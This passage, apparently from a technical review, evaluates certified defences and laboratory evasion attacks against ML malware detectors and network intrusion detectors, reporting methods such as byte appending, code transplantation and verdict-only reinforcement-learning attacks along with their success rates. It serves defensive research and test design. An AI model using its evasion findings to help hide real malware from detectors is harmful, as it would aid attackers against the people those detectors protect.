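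*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller pieces, of 512 to 4,096 bytes, and extended the proof to inserted content. At worst, an inserted piece adds a benign vote without removing a malicious one, so it narrows the gap by one vote instead of two. In the example of 29 to 11, the file could gain 17 new pieces and still have a malicious majority. Content inserted in the middle of a file would shift everything after it and change what falls into each later piece. To prevent this, the method pads the header and every section of the program to a whole number of pieces before cutting.

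They tested on files of up to one megabyte that were newer than the training files. With MalConv and 512-byte pieces, certified accuracy was 93.5% for overwriting a stretch equal to 10% of the file, and 94.9% for inserting that much. At 40%, the figures were 62.5% and 88.5%. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 50% for overwriting and at 100% for insertion. A better model could not prevent this, because an attacker who overwrites half a file or doubles its length controls half the votes. When Gibert and colleagues doubled the length of files by injecting benign content, detection fell considerably. An attacker can reach this limit, since appending harmless bytes to a program is easy.

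An attack below the limit, tested on 500 malware files, combined four kinds of insertion, including 10,000 appended bytes. It cut ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 33.0%. The chunk-voting version still detected 85.2% of the files, and the certificate had guaranteed at least 81.6%. The small gap suggests that the proof is not overly pessimistic for this type of attack.

### Deleting bytes at random

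RS-Del, the method of Huang, Marchant and colleagues, covers edits anywhere in the file. The detector deletes each byte with a fixed probability and classifies what is left. It repeats this at least a thousand times with new random deletions and returns the majority classification. The certificate is a limit on edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into another.

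The proof rests on the chance that the random deletions remove everything the attacker changed. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes and each byte has a probability p of deletion. With probability pʳ, all r replaced bytes disappear, and what remains is exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original. The attacker can therefore influence at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the votes on the original file is malicious, the share on the modified file is at least μ − 1 + pʳ. The detector keeps flagging the file as long as this is at least one half, which gives

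r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p

The paper proves that mixing in insertions and deletions doesn't help the attacker. With p = 99.5% and 95% of the votes malicious, the certificate covers 119 bytes. A unanimous vote raises this only to 138. The table compares that ceiling, calculated from the formula, with results on one of the paper's two datasets, where the undefended network was 98.9% accurate.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified distance | Ceiling for a unanimous vote |
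| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The typical file is already at or near the ceiling, so a better model or more votes would hardly extend its certificate; the detector would have to delete more bytes. To cover 10,000 bytes under the same majority rule, it would have to delete about 99.993% of each file, leaving about 70 bytes of a one-megabyte program to classify. The trade-off was worse on the second dataset, where certifying 68 bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

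At a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% for a distance of 128 bytes. This distance is arguably large enough to be useful. Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran a commercial set of hand-written signature rules on a sample of programs and found that, in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore break most of those matches with an edit that RS-Del can certify against.

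Attacks on learned detectors usually add far more than 128 bytes. Those that Gibert and colleagues ran insert from 1,024 bytes to 10,000 or more, and some in the benchmark of Ponte and colleagues inject megabytes. Restricting the attacker to insertions doesn't help much, because the ceiling for a unanimous vote stays the same.

In the RS-Del paper's tests, four of the six attacks made changes well beyond the certified distance. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate of the tested models against four of the six attacks. This result is experimental, so a stronger attack could overturn it without contradicting the proof.

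Moving the threshold extends the certificate for malware but shortens the one for benign files. This raised the median certified distance for malware to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The formula implies that a detector can reach that distance only if a malicious vote share of about 5% or less is enough to flag a file.

Unlike chunk voting, RS-Del gives a probabilistic guarantee. A large file has too many possible deletions to average over, so the detector estimates μ from a random sample and uses a conservative lower bound on it in the formula. The resulting certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. If the sample does not clearly favor either label, the detector abstains, and the operator must decide whether to block the file.

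Gibert and colleagues report that chunk voting resisted attacks much better than RS-Del, but they say they deleted only 3% of the bytes. At that rate the formula gives a certified distance of zero, even for a unanimous vote. Their results therefore don't show how RS-Del performs at the deletion rates it was designed for, 90% to 99.9%. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) have since let the deletion rate vary with input length. This might suit programs, but they tested it on four text-classification tasks, not on malware.

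### Scores that cannot fall

Limits on the size of a change fit malware poorly, because victims don't look at a program's bytes and won't notice if it doubles in length. Monotonic detectors limit the type of change instead. The designer picks features that an attacker can easily add but not easily remove, and constrains the model so that adding a feature never lowers the score. In the invented Drebin example at the start of this report, adding two harmless-looking features with weights of −0.7 took an app's score below the threshold. A monotonic linear detector has no negative weights, so adding features could not do that. This guarantee is deterministic and holds for any number of additions.

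Choosing the features takes most of the work. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through about 200,000 yes/no features of Windows programs and kept about half. They kept imported libraries, since a program can import a library without using it but may stop working if it loses one it needs. They replaced counts of file operations with features such as "opens at least 32 files", which extra operations can switch on but not off. An attacker can strip a trusted company's signature from a file but can't forge one, so the signature feature became "not signed by this company". They dropped network addresses and header metadata, which attackers can change at will.

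Averaged over five test dates, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". They recovered most of it by pairing a monotonic detector with a second detector and flagging a file if either one did. One pair caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The monotonic detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points, which an attacker cannot reduce by adding to files. An attacker might still evade detection on the other 17. Both detectors had to run at stricter thresholds because the pair's false-positive rate is nearly the sum of their individual rates.

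The proof depends on a judgement about what attackers can do. If a malware author finds another way to do what an imported library did, the feature disappears and the score may fall. Incer and colleagues acknowledge that such rewriting is often possible and argue only that it takes more effort.

The constraint can also fail in the implementation. A version of MalConv with non-negative weights was meant to stop attackers from evading detection by adding benign content. Gibert and colleagues point out that this protection disappears if the network ends in a softmax, a layer that compares a malicious output with a benign one. Added content can then raise the benign output more than the malicious one, even though no weight is negative. They report that the model supplied by the organisers of a public evasion competition had this flaw. In tests by Saha and colleagues, a non-negative MalConv had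 an accuracy of only 88.36% and was still vulnerable to black-box attacks.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) later generalized this idea in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They started from a list of transformations that an attacker can apply, such as adding a section, and called a detector robust if no sequence of these transformations turns a flagged program into an unflagged one. They proved that any monotonic detector is robust if the transformations can only raise the values of its features. They also proved the converse, that one can rewrite every robust detector as a monotonic detector on suitably processed features, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find those features.

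Their experiments show how much depends on the features. They ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malware files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack:

| Features | Model | Area under the ROC curve | Files that resisted every attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
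| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER features, the monotonicity constraint gave no protection. Adding one kind of byte lowers the recorded frequencies of the others, so attackers can reduce these features by adding content. On the hand-picked features, the ordinary model resisted nearly as well as the monotonic one and distinguished malware from benign files much better. Most of the measured resistance therefore came from the choice of features. Requiring the proof lowered the area under the curve by a further 16 points and raised resistance by one point, which is a poor trade if these eight attacks are typical. The trade would be better against an attacker with more than a minute per attempt, because the ordinary model's 99% resistance might fall while the proof would still hold.

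Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network to find combinations of EMBER features that attacks do not lower. It resisted every attack on 96% of files, and its area under the curve was 93.0%. They don't call it certified, because it learned from examples of attacks and may fail against other kinds of attack.

Detectors that run a program can use the same constraint. The model in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) reads a log of the program's actions as it grows. Once the model has flagged the program, later actions cannot reverse the verdict. The model lost some accuracy on complete logs.

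### A certificate for EMBER features

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, tried to certify a detector based on EMBER features without constraining the model. They divided the 2,381 features of a later EMBER version into groups of about 50. To classify a file, the detector makes 50 altered copies of the file's feature vector. According to the paper, it sets a random 20% of the groups in each copy to zero and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. A set of decision trees trained on similarly altered malware classifies the copies, and the detector uses the majority label.

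The claimed guarantee is a radius R in feature space, calculated as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

Here p_lower is a cautious estimate, at 99.9% confidence, of the share of copies that support the verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 votes are for "malicious", p_lower is about 0.78 and R is about 0.23. The verdict is then supposed to hold for every feature vector within a straight-line distance of 0.23.

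This radius is very small, at most about 0.3 even with 50 unanimous votes. If the features are in EMBER's raw units, appending a single byte raises the file size by one, which moves the vector more than three times the radius.

A more serious problem is that the formula comes from a theorem about Gaussian noise on every feature, but this detector leaves any given feature unchanged in 72% of the copies, sets it to zero in 20% and adds noise to it in only 8%. For example, a detector might flag a file if one feature is no higher than some positive cut-off. If a file sits exactly on the cut-off, the detector flags all the unchanged copies, all the zeroed ones and half the noisy ones, or 96% in total, and the formula gives a radius of a little over 0.2. Yet the smallest increase in that feature changes the verdict on all the unchanged copies and leaves only 24% flagged. Decision trees use cut-offs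 of this kind, so the published radii measure how stable a verdict is under random noise and do not prove that the verdict holds within them.

The tests also mostly measure resistance to changes in the feature vectors. On unmodified files, the smoothed detector was 99.81% accurate and the ordinary one 99.75%. Giri and colleagues then rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's machine code while preserving what it does. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% and the smoothed one 99.86%, so rewriting alone hardly evaded either. The two differed noticeably only when the researchers also added noise to the feature vectors. With 40% of the groups affected, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on this sort of noise, and random noise is a weaker test than an attacker who picks the most damaging change. The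 noise may also produce vectors that no real program has.

They repeated the experiment with MalConv, this time corrupting bytes. At 40% corruption, accuracy fell to 65.54% for the ordinary network and to 94.76% for the smoothed one. The ordinary network lost accuracy because it flagged most of the benign files. That is a serious fault, but it isn't evasion, because the network still caught all the malware.

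### False positives and new malware

None of these proofs limits the number of false alarms, so a detector that flags every file could be certified for all malware. Certified accuracy rules out such a detector because it counts errors on benign files, but it can be high even when the false-positive rate is too high for practical use. The eight-window version of DRSM misclassified 2.21% of a test set that was about half benign, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 4.4%. Incer and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at about 1%, but most alarms would still be false where malware is rare.

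A certificate can also guarantee that a wrong verdict will not change within the certified limits. If the detector misses malware from a new family, RS-Del may certify that the file will still be classified as benign after a hundred edits. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts results on future files only to the extent that they resemble the test files.

The monotonic detector of Incer and colleagues shows how quickly that resemblance can fade. A version trained on scans from before late July 2013 caught 76.8% of malware in the scans that immediately followed, at a false-positive rate of 0.8%. On scans from June 2014, it caught 45.1%, and the false-positive rate rose to 5.5%. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell similarly, from 85.0% to 47.9%. Additions still couldn't hide malware that the monotonic detector flagged, but the detector flagged far less malware. Incer and colleagues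 conclude that such detectors need regular retraining. A retrained monotonic model keeps its guarantee by construction, whereas users of chunk voting or RS-Del must recompute the certificate for each file after every update.

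## Laboratory attacks on malware detectors

Most detectors have no robustness certificate, and the certificates that exist cover only small or restricted changes. Most evidence about evasion therefore comes from researchers who attack a detector in the laboratory and count how many files get past it. The count depends heavily on how they run the attack. In two otherwise identical tests, one published defence let through about 3% of modified malware when the attack did not take the whole defence into account, and about 95% when it did.

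### How to run an attack test

Researchers should begin a test by stating what the attacker knows about the detector and which changes the attacker may make. One attack can outperform another because it has a better method for selecting changes, or because its designers allowed a wider range of changes. Readers can't tell which explanation is right unless every attack in the comparison is allowed the same changes.

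The researchers then fix the detection threshold, which determines the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues ran one attack against one of their hardened detectors at three thresholds. The evasion rate was 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%, although the set of attacked files also changed with the threshold. Allowing more false positives makes any detector harder to evade, so defences need to be compared at the same false-positive rate.

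The malware should be newer than the training data, and when detectors are compared, it should come from the common malware set, the files that every detector flagged before the attack. The labelling rule also affects the evasion rate. McFadden and colleagues' attack had an evasion rate of 78.8% when they counted an Android app as malicious if at least two of VirusTotal's products flagged it. When they required four products, the rate rose to 94.1%. They explain that malware is easier to recognise under the stricter rule, so the substitute model the attacker practises on becomes a better guide to the target.

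Next, the researchers raise the attack budget until nearly every file evades detection or the evasion rate stops rising. If the rate levels off well below 100% even with an unlimited budget, they should suspect that the attack has got stuck before concluding that the detector is robust.

The attack also has to be adapted to the defence. Many defences add a second model that looks for signs of tampering, and this model will usually detect an attack that only tries to fool the first. Testing with such an attack measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

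Training and many attacks involve random choices, such as a network's starting weights, so researchers should repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds. McFadden and colleagues use ten seeds and report how much the results vary.

### Checking that modified files still run

Attack tests on real programs also need to check that the modified malware still works. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and concluded that weak checks had inflated the published evasion rates. Most of the earlier researchers confirmed that a modified app could be rebuilt and installed, and some also launched it. But malicious code often runs in a background service that shows nothing on the screen, so an app can launch normally even after its harmful part has stopped working. Another common check, tapping the screen at random, runs little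 of an app's code.

Scano and colleagues instead run the original and the modified app and compare their logs and the system functions that each one calls. None of the ten earlier studies compared function calls in this way. Two runs of the same program can also differ by chance. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that monitor running programs, ran each original and each modified file five times in an isolated environment. Differences between runs of the same original show how much variation to expect without any modification.

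In their review, Scano and colleagues are particularly critical of transplantation, in which the attacker copies a piece of a harmless app, and everything that piece depends on, into the malware. They argue that this adds so much material that apps often fail to build, although the method is usually defended on the grounds that the added code never runs and so can't disturb the rest. They rate the share of apps that still work as low for two of the four transplantation attacks they reviewed and medium for the other two. Their own attack makes smaller edits, which can avoid this problem, and they report high evasion rates against four detectors under the stricter check.

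Ponte and colleagues left some attacks out of their benchmark because the attacks need commercial tools or are known to corrupt files. That keeps broken programs out of the results, but it leaves the detectors untested against those kinds of changes, which a more careful programmer might be able to make without breaking the program.

### REPLICANT: attacks that see only the verdict

McFadden and colleagues published the largest test of this kind in August 2026. Their attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which changes to make to an Android app and when to submit the app to the detector. The detector returns only its verdict, and the attack can submit each app at most twenty times.

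REPLICANT develops its attack on a substitute detector trained on one half of a year's apps. It then attacks a target trained on the other half, using malware from the year after the target's training data. The detectors are of seven types, ranging from linear models such as Sec-SVM to neural networks. Each type is trained in three feature spaces (379, 10,000 and 11,912 features) and on two different years of data, which makes 42 detectors. Pairing every substitute with every target gives 42 × 42 = 1,764 settings.

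Averaged over all of these, REPLICANT got 78.8% of the files past the target. When the substitute was of the same type as the target and used the same features, the rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries per file. When type, features and training year all differed, the rate was still 73.0%.

Each of the paper's 379,680 "attack evaluations" is a run of one attack in one setting, not a file. Combining ten attacks, 1,764 settings, two versions of the dataset and ten seeds gives 352,800 of them. The runs reuse the same apps and detectors many times, so the total is not a statistical sample size.

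All the attacks drew on the same stock of changes, pieces of code that earlier researchers had taken from harmless apps for transplantation. The results show why this matters:

| Attack | Evasion rate, all settings | Average queries per file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Greedy attack of Pierazzi and colleagues | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random choice of changes | 59.4% | 10.4 |
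| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 11.7 |

Choosing changes at random worked about as well as two published attacks, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid. Much of the success therefore came from the stock of changes, and the two attacks' methods of choosing among them added little in these conditions. The comparison could not have shown this if each attack had used its own stock. It puts both attacks at a slight disadvantage, because they were designed for targets that reveal a score and here had to use the substitute's score instead. McFadden and colleagues also gave AdvDroidZero a smaller stock of 662 changes because it did worse with the full one.

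REPLICANT's evasion rate fell to 43.3% when it was used as a plain transfer attack. A test that relied on transfer alone would therefore have made the same detectors look much safer.

The 78.8% figure may overstate the share of evasions that would work in practice and understate the overall miss rate under attack. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code affects an app's features, and the attack then operates on feature vectors rather than on rebuilt apps. If transplantation breaks apps as often as Scano and colleagues believe, the share of working evasions is lower. The test also covers only malware that every detector had flagged. The detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022 without any attack. If REPLICANT evaded detection with 78.8% of the rest, the miss rate under attack would be about 1 − 0.362 × 0.212, or 92%.

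### When the attacker gains new changes

McFadden and colleagues then hardened the seven types of detector with fifteen rounds of adversarial training. They used either REPLICANT or the greedy attack to produce the modified malware, and tested the hardened detectors against both attacks. In this experiment the attacker had full access to the detector, and all the detectors used Drebin features.

| Attack used in training | Evasion rate of REPLICANT | Evasion rate of the greedy attack |
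| --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT worked better against both attacks than training on the greedy attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to REPLICANT's greater variety, as it tries many combinations of changes while it learns, whereas the greedy attack reuses a small set.

Some large differences don't show up in the averages. After training on the greedy attack, a set of decision trees had an evasion rate of 7.8% against that attack but 77.4% against REPLICANT. The greedy attack was stronger against one neural network that had trained on REPLICANT, getting 51.2% of files past it compared with REPLICANT's 18.2%. Testing only with the attack that is strongest on average would have missed this weakness.

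Jurečková and colleagues reported near-zero evasion rates after repeated rounds of attack and retraining on Windows malware, but their result has the same problem. They used one attack tool, MAB-Malware, both to produce the training files and to test the retrained detectors. Their figures show that the detectors learned to stop MAB-Malware, and a different tool might have evaded them much more often.

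A defender also can't know every change that attackers will find. To measure the effect, McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half the stock of changes, and at first restricted the attacker to the same half. They then gave the attacker the missing changes, a tenth of the full stock at a time, while keeping the detectors the same. REPLICANT's evasion rate rose from 8.7% with half the stock to 91.3% with all of it. For detectors trained on the greedy attack, the evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

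The protection almost disappeared against the new changes, even though they were of the same general kind as the old ones. This is probably because training had taught the detectors to discount the harmless-looking features that the old changes could add, but not those that only the new changes could add. Researchers who test a hardened detector should therefore keep some kinds of change out of its training, just as they keep some files out.

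Adversarial training also worsened performance on unmodified files. Training on REPLICANT lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%. McFadden and colleagues use F1 as their main measure of ordinary performance, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from extra false alarms.

### Retraining a hardened detector

A detector in use needs regular retraining because of concept drift, and retraining can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors over three years of apps. Monthly retraining meant labelling the 400 apps about which the model was least certain and adding them to the training data. The F1 scores and evasion rates below are averages over the whole period:

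| Detector | F1 score | Evasion rate, white-box attack | Evasion rate, black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrained | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Retrained monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, never retrained | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then retrained monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrained monthly with newly modified malware | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

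Ordinary retraining kept the detectors more accurate but gave almost no protection against evasion. When the researchers retrained hardened detectors this way, the white-box evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Running the attack on each month's new malware and adding the modified copies to the training data prevented this increase, with almost no loss in F1.

The evasion rates under 1% are probably too optimistic, because REPLICANT used the strategy it had learned at the start for all three years. In the previous experiment, an attacker with full access to the hardened detectors had an evasion rate of 9.9%. The last row is good evidence that hardening can survive retraining, but weak evidence about an attacker who also retrains every month.

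### Defences that stop one attack and not another

In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested AdvDA, a Windows detector designed to cope with drift. AdvDA turns each program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Each month it trains on 500 newly labelled files alongside older ones and learns to represent old and new files similarly.

They attacked it in two ways. The feature-space attack has full access to the network and shifts the value of every pixel slightly. The file-level attack, MalGuise, comes from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. It rearranges how parts of a program's code connect, aims to keep the behaviour the same, and receives only the detector's score. The table gives average results over five months and three false-positive rates:

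| Detector | Evasion rate, small pixel changes | Evasion rate, larger pixel changes | Evasion rate, MalGuise | Detection rate, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on MalGuise files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on but gave no protection against the other. The 3.2% evasion rate also depended on the size of the pixel changes. When the changes were four times as large, the same detector had an evasion rate of 75.9%. Training on the larger changes cut this to 12.1%, but the detection rate on unmodified malware fell to 57.5%.

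For the undefended detector, the 100% figure is purely a feature-space result, because the pixels represent the program's contents and shifting all of them would normally break the program. MalGuise produces modified program files, so its 13% is more relevant to a defender, provided those files still work. Li and colleagues rely on MalGuise's design to keep them working.

Even so, the 13% may be too low. When Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against MalConv to check their copy of the attack, more than 90% of the files evaded detection. They think AdvDA resists better because MalGuise alters only scattered parts of the image, while the network responds mostly to overall patterns. They add that AdvDA's score therefore gives the attack little information about which changes help. A search with so little guidance can miss evasive files that exist, so a different search method might find more.

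They suggest running both kinds of hardened detector together and flagging a file if either one does, so an attacker would have to evade both. They haven't tested this, and the combination would produce more false positives than either detector alone.

### Four errors in tests of adversarial training

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to find out when adversarial training helps. They varied the dataset, the features, the type of model and the attack used in training, and then tested the detectors against the greedy attack and EvadeDroid. They also identified four assumptions that lead researchers to the wrong conclusions.

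One is that robust accuracy, the share of attacked malware that a detector still flags, shows how much the training helped. Some detectors resist an attack fairly well before any hardening. Bostani and colleagues therefore measure the improvement as a share of the room for improvement. If R_v is the robust accuracy before adversarial training and R_h the robust accuracy after it, both in percent, then

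relative robustness = 100 × (R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v)

Suppose training raises one detector from 20% to 60% and another from 50% to 70%. The relative robustness is 50% for the first and 40% for the second, so the training helped the first more. Relative robustness is the right measure for judging a training method, but someone choosing a detector to install should prefer the one that reached 70%, other things being equal.

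An attack that uses no knowledge of the model can be more effective than one that uses full knowledge, although researchers tend to assume that full knowledge is the worst case. In most of the tests on neural networks hardened with one feature-space attack, EvadeDroid, which uses no knowledge of the model, was more effective than the greedy attack, which uses full knowledge. In principle, an attacker with full knowledge could copy a less informed attacker and do just as well, as long as both can make the same changes. But a particular attack may use the knowledge badly or be limited to a poorer set of changes. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

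Bostani and colleagues also challenge a third belief, that repeating an experiment makes its result reliable. They found that the F1 score of the same model could vary between runs, and for large studies they recommend fixing the random seed so that other researchers can reproduce each result exactly. McFadden and colleagues instead repeat everything with ten seeds. This seems better where computing time allows, because a fixed seed makes a result repeatable without showing whether it was a fluke. For example, when Bostani and colleagues trained decision trees against attacks that could change 50, 55 or 60 features, the robust accuracy was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2% respectively. If each figure comes from a single seed, nobody can tell whether 55 changes is a bad setting or the middle run was unlucky. The argument for a fixed seed is mainly that it saves time, since their study took over six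 months even without an exhaustive search.

An attack is realistic only if the malware still works and the changes survive the defender's automatic clean-up. The last assumption leaves out the second condition. For example, some attacks only add entries to an app's manifest, which a defender may be able to filter out, so a detector gains little by learning to resist them.

The experiments also include an exception to the common advice to train on realistic attacks. A neural network with Drebin features that was trained on the greedy attack reached a robust accuracy of 63.6% against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same kind of network, trained on an unrealistic feature-space attack that changes a limited number of features, reached 59.3% against the greedy attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

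This looks inconsistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that training on feature-space attacks gave no protection against file-level ones. Bostani and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results, which is that training on one attack protects against another to the extent that the two change the same features. Slight shifts to every pixel have little in common with MalGuise's scattered edits, whereas two attacks that switch on some of the same Android features can overlap a good deal.

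### The 2025 re-test of published defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks it is first tested against. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) used a new white-box attack to re-test seven published defences for Android detectors and an undefended neural network. All eight detectors use 10,000 yes/no features of the kind Drebin uses.

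Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that earlier tests used poorly suited attacks. Many attacks come from research on images and calculate fractional changes, such as raising a feature by 0.3. A yes/no feature can't change by a fraction, so the researcher has to round, and rounding can spoil the attack. With one of the usual rounding methods, a well-known attack evaded the undefended network only 49.45% of the time. When they instead applied the largest changes first and stopped as soon as the file evaded detection, the rate was 100%. Researchers can guard against this problem by trying an attack on an undefended detector first and, if it fails there, fixing it before drawing any conclusion about a defence.

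Their own attack looks for the smallest number of feature changes that works, and it targets any second model as well as the main one. The table gives its evasion rate for three budgets:

| Detector | False-positive rate, no attack | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Four defences with a second model but no adversarial training | 4.3–10.6% | 91.2–97.5% | 100% | 100% |
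| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training on one attack) | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training on a mixture of attacks) | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA (adversarial training and a second model) | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

Adding a second model without adversarial training gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it. Adversarial training raised the median number of changes needed for a successful evasion from 4 for the undefended network to 30 for AT-MaxMA. When attackers could make unlimited changes, every defence failed on more than 94% of the malware.

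PAD-SMA's evasion rates differed more between tests than those of any other defence. It combines a main model with a second model that flags suspicious files. Its developers tried 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes, and none had an evasion rate above 16.55%. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran their attack without accounting for the second model, every file evaded the main model, but the second model flagged 96.68% of them, so the evasion rate was 3.32%. When the attack accounted for both models, the rate was 94.56%.

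AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA wrongly flagged about 10% of benign apps, three times as many as the undefended network. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't set the detectors to a common false-positive rate, so some of the extra resistance may come from flagging more apps overall. These defences might look considerably weaker at a rate of 1% or below, which a product would need.

The attack also works only in feature space, so evasion rates for real malware could be lower. The result still undermines the original claims about PAD-SMA, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compare it with earlier attacks that also relied on feature gradients.

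### What a low evasion rate shows

A low evasion rate shows that the detector resisted the attacks the researchers tried. A better attack may exist, so the share of files the detector still caught is only an upper bound on its robustness to the same kinds of change. For PAD-SMA, the earlier tests put that bound at about 83%, and the re-test lowered it to about 5%.

Researchers get a tighter bound if they run several attacks and count a file as evaded when any of them succeeds. This would have helped with the neural network that the greedy attack evaded half the time but REPLICANT mostly failed to evade.

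A low evasion rate deserves more weight if the same attack nearly always succeeds against similar undefended detectors, since that rules out a broken attack. If the defenders trained on the same changes that the attack used, the rate deserves less weight. In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, the evasion rate was 9% with that overlap and 91% without it.

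## Laboratory attacks on network intrusion detectors

Researchers attack network intrusion detectors with many of the methods used against malware detectors, but it is harder to know whether the attacks produce traffic that could exist on a real network. Researchers can check a modified app by running it, but many tests of network detectors never send a packet. In these tests, researchers change the numbers in a table of flow statistics and count how many of the changed rows the detector classifies as benign.

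### What an attacker can change in a flow

An attacker usually controls one end of a connection. They can pad their own packets, send extra ones or wait longer between them, but they can't control how the victim's machine responds. The attack also has to keep working, so a flood must still send traffic fast enough to overwhelm its target. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, also consider an attacker who controls a router along the path. That attacker can interfere with other people's traffic but can't alter an encrypted packet undetected.

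The statistics of a flow also depend on one another. Suppose a malicious flow has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes and lasts two seconds. The software then computes rates of 3,000 bytes and five packets per second. A feature-space attack might lower the byte rate to 1,500 and leave everything else unchanged. No traffic has those statistics, because 6,000 bytes in two seconds is 3,000 bytes per second. The attacker can reach 1,500 in real traffic by spreading the same packets over four seconds, but that also doubles the duration and halves the packet rate.

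The error can favour either side. For example, suppose two hypothetical detectors flag scores above 4. Detector P's score is the byte rate in thousands plus the duration in seconds, and detector Q's is the byte rate in thousands plus 0.6 times the packet rate.

| | Detector P | Detector Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original flow | 3 + 2 = 5, flagged | 3 + 3 = 6, flagged |
| Only the byte rate changed (impossible) | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, missed | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, flagged |
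| Packets really slowed down | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, flagged | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, missed |

The feature-space test counts an evasion of P that can't happen and misses a real evasion of Q. A more flexible attack would also have lowered the packet rate. But these tests usually cap the change to each feature, and one real modification can exceed several caps at once. Jin and Apostolaki raise the same objection to certificates for flow statistics, because injecting a single dummy packet can easily move a flow outside the certified region.

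After Zaro restored such relations, detection rates shifted slightly, in both directions. Under the most damaging attack, a convolutional network's detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, while a transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%.

Turning the modified numbers back into packets can undo much of an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used an attack that represents 235 packets as an image and changes only the bits that record the gaps between packets. The changed image shifted the detector's score as intended, but when they saved it as a packet recording and read it back, the score returned almost to its original malicious value. This happened because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward.

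### Discarding impossible flows

Some researchers check the modified flows against a list of rules and throw out those that break one. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) did this on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark. For instance, each flow had to belong to exactly one protocol, and a TCP flow had to use a service that runs over TCP. Up to 80.3% of modified flows failed, depending on the attack. The flows that passed were usually much less effective. Against a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), one gradient attack's "severity", the paper's measure of success, fell from 48.0% to 4.3%.

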